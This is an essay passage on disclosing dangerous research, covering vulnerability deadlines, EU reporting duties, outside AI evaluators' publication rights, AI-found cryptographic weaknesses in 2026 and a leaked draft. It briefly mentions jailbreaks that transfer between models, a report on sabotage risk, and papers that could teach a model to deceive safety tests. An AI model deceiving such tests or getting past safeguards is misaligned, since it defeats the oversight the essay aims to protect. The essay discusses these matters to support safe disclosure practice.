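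The researchers should therefore give developers the full details first and set a date for publication. On that date they could publish the general type of technique, the checking program and the advice to scroll up. They could withhold the exact instructions and the data on unnoticed alterations, which mostly help persuaders, but share them with other researchers who want to test the result.

The answer would be different for a technique such as patient, friendly questioning. Honest advisers use it too, so no program could reliably pick out the manipulators, and a warning might only make people suspicious of friendliness. Publishing the research would then mostly teach persuaders what works. Publishing might still be worthwhile if teachers and doctors could use the technique for good, a benefit that Shevlane and Dafoe's framework leaves out.

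### Deadlines and duties to report

Coordinated disclosure needs a deadline because without one a software maker can leave a flaw unrepaired for years. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days, since secrecy then protects fewer people. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, about a week after each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, without technical details.

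The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act adds a legal duty to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of such an attack on its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but it doesn't have to publish how the attack works.

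Private reporting doesn't always lead to a fix. Shapiro and Siegel, citing a study for the US Congress, write that companies tell the government about their weaknesses more readily if the law protects them from liability, but that this protection also makes them less likely to fix the problems. A government may also want to use a flaw itself. The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

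AI has no equally settled system. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a centre that would pass reports on to all affected developers. The centre would help because a jailbreak found in one company's model often works on others, so a private report to one developer may leave the rest exposed.

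### What outside evaluators may publish

AI laboratories also let outside evaluators test their models and safeguards, and have to agree with them on what the evaluators may publish. A description of how a safeguard fails is evidence of risk, but it also helps anyone trying to get past that safeguard. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access its own risk assessors have. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

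Evaluators with less access have fewer publication rights. SecureBio, which was reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needed Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, announced in November, let it redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR (2026) read the full text of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of the company's models, then assessed how much Anthropic had removed from the public version and whether its stated reasons were good. This gave the removed passages an outside review without making them public.

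The arrangement has limits. Before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, and the same facts can be both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that objects to too many redactions may worry about losing access, even if the contract protects its right to object.

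### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments private. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to *post-quantum* cryptography. These newer methods rest on different mathematics and should also withstand a future quantum computer.

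Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

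This is close to publishing a defence without the attack. A bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it, so the details of the flaw would help most defenders very little. They would help attackers much more, because many organisations will take years to make the change and would be exposed until they finish. Here a defence exists but spreads slowly, which under Shevlane and Dafoe's factors favours announcing the problem and withholding the method.

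It is less clear how long the secret will last. Two companies separately found weaknesses but didn't say whether they were the same ones. The American agencies expect cybercriminals and foreign adversaries to gain such AI capabilities too, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. If a rival laboratory is a few months behind, secrecy helps only for those months. Someone who records encrypted messages today can also keep them until the method becomes known.

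The NSA's guidance also revealed part of the secret by listing encryption methods for operators to find and remove. Soghoian recounts that the programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this list that the hidden discovery might be a way for ordinary computers to attack *elliptic curves*, a widely used family of encryption methods. The security writer Bruce Schneier then heard from a source that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", and Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from it. Attackers may now know where to look, but they still have to find the method.

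### A leaked draft and a false alarm

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks in detail, because neither affected any system in use. The company was more cautious with a 283-page draft on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. On 15 November, an employee posted it in a private chat for about 20 cryptographers meeting at MIT and asked them to share it only with close collaborators.

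According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, rumours soon spread that Anthropic could break RSA-2048, which secures much of online banking. Somebody who had been briefed posted a coded version of the paper's title, and others decoded it the next morning. When Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, they showed that the attack was far slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who blamed the panic on everyone who had kept the secret. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, blames the people who speculated and wishes they had waited for the disclosure.

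Sharing the draft privately gave experts time to work out that the result was harmless. But it is easier for 20 people to keep a paper's details secret than to hide that it has alarmed them, and outsiders who hear only about the alarm will imagine something worse. Once the experts had agreed that the draft did not threaten systems in use, Anthropic could have said so in a short public statement with little downside.

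### The case for openness

Outsiders need to test a claim to judge it, which is easy when the claim is a complete attack. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that researchers can share the code so that others can check that it recovers keys. Smaller improvements, such as a faster attack on a weakened cipher, need experts to check them, and even a computer-checked proof may prove something slightly different from what people think it does.

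A laboratory with a complete attack could also demonstrate it without publishing it. Outsiders would pick a key, and the laboratory would return a message signed with it. But cryptographers call a method broken as soon as it is weaker than promised, even if the attack is still too slow to run, and an attack that slow couldn't be demonstrated this way. The December claim did get some independent support. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. That should reassure people who trust the agency, though they still can't see the evidence.

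Vague warnings also make it hard to respond sensibly. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush through expensive upgrades and break important systems. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, but the *Financial Times* later reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048. An organisation that knew which method was weak could replace that one first.

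The people who decide what to withhold have incentives to withhold too much. Swire argues that government agencies keep more secret about computer security than is good for society because they face no market test. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 homeland security officials and industry staff, 67% said the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had grown since 2000, and only five people said it had shrunk. Shapiro adds, in an article quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *Secrecy is Unsafe* (2007), that officials who restrict information cut themselves off from outside experts who are often better at finding weaknesses and solutions. Schneier's *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004) goes further, arguing that secrecy usually adds only a false sense of security.

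### The case for restraint

Researchers cannot take back a method once they have published it, so they have good reason to wait if the danger is large and unclear, provided that somebody will review the decision later. *Protecting Sensitive Information* argues for this kind of voluntary restraint by people who write about possible terrorist attacks, partly because governments would need extraordinary powers to enforce it.

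Researchers can limit what they publish without doing less research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites her argument against slowing research. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Goldwasser's argument justifies continuing that research, but it doesn't settle how much of it to publish.

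Withholding details is harder to justify when they are the only way to check a claim that costs other people a great deal of money. A standing group of trusted outsiders could help. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that 21 cryptographers formed one during the November rumours. In its statement on the lattice papers, the group asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent. Reports of failed attacks would help defenders choose replacement systems and would give attackers little beyond a list of approaches to skip. If the group could also examine withheld attacks, as METR examined Anthropic's redactions, the public would not have to rely only on governments and the companies.

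### Readers who are adversaries

A state intelligence service will read anything that researchers publish about its methods. By Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, it gains less from a description of an attack than a moderately skilled criminal does, because it can find many methods itself. It may gain more from learning what defenders have noticed. A report that lists every clue that exposed an operation also shows the service which mistakes to avoid. Investigators can leave some clues out of the report and share them privately with platforms.

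Developers train AI models on published text, so a paper that explains how to deceive a safety test may teach a later model both what such deception looks like and how to do it. Developers can leave the paper out of the training data, and some researchers make this easier by putting a unique string of characters in their documents. The string works only if every developer looks for it and every copy of the text includes it. Many models can also search the web, so a model may find a paper it was never trained on. For tests that depend on surprise, such as a staged chance to break the rules, researchers can publish the general design and the results but keep the scenarios private, though other researchers then need access to the scenarios to check the results.
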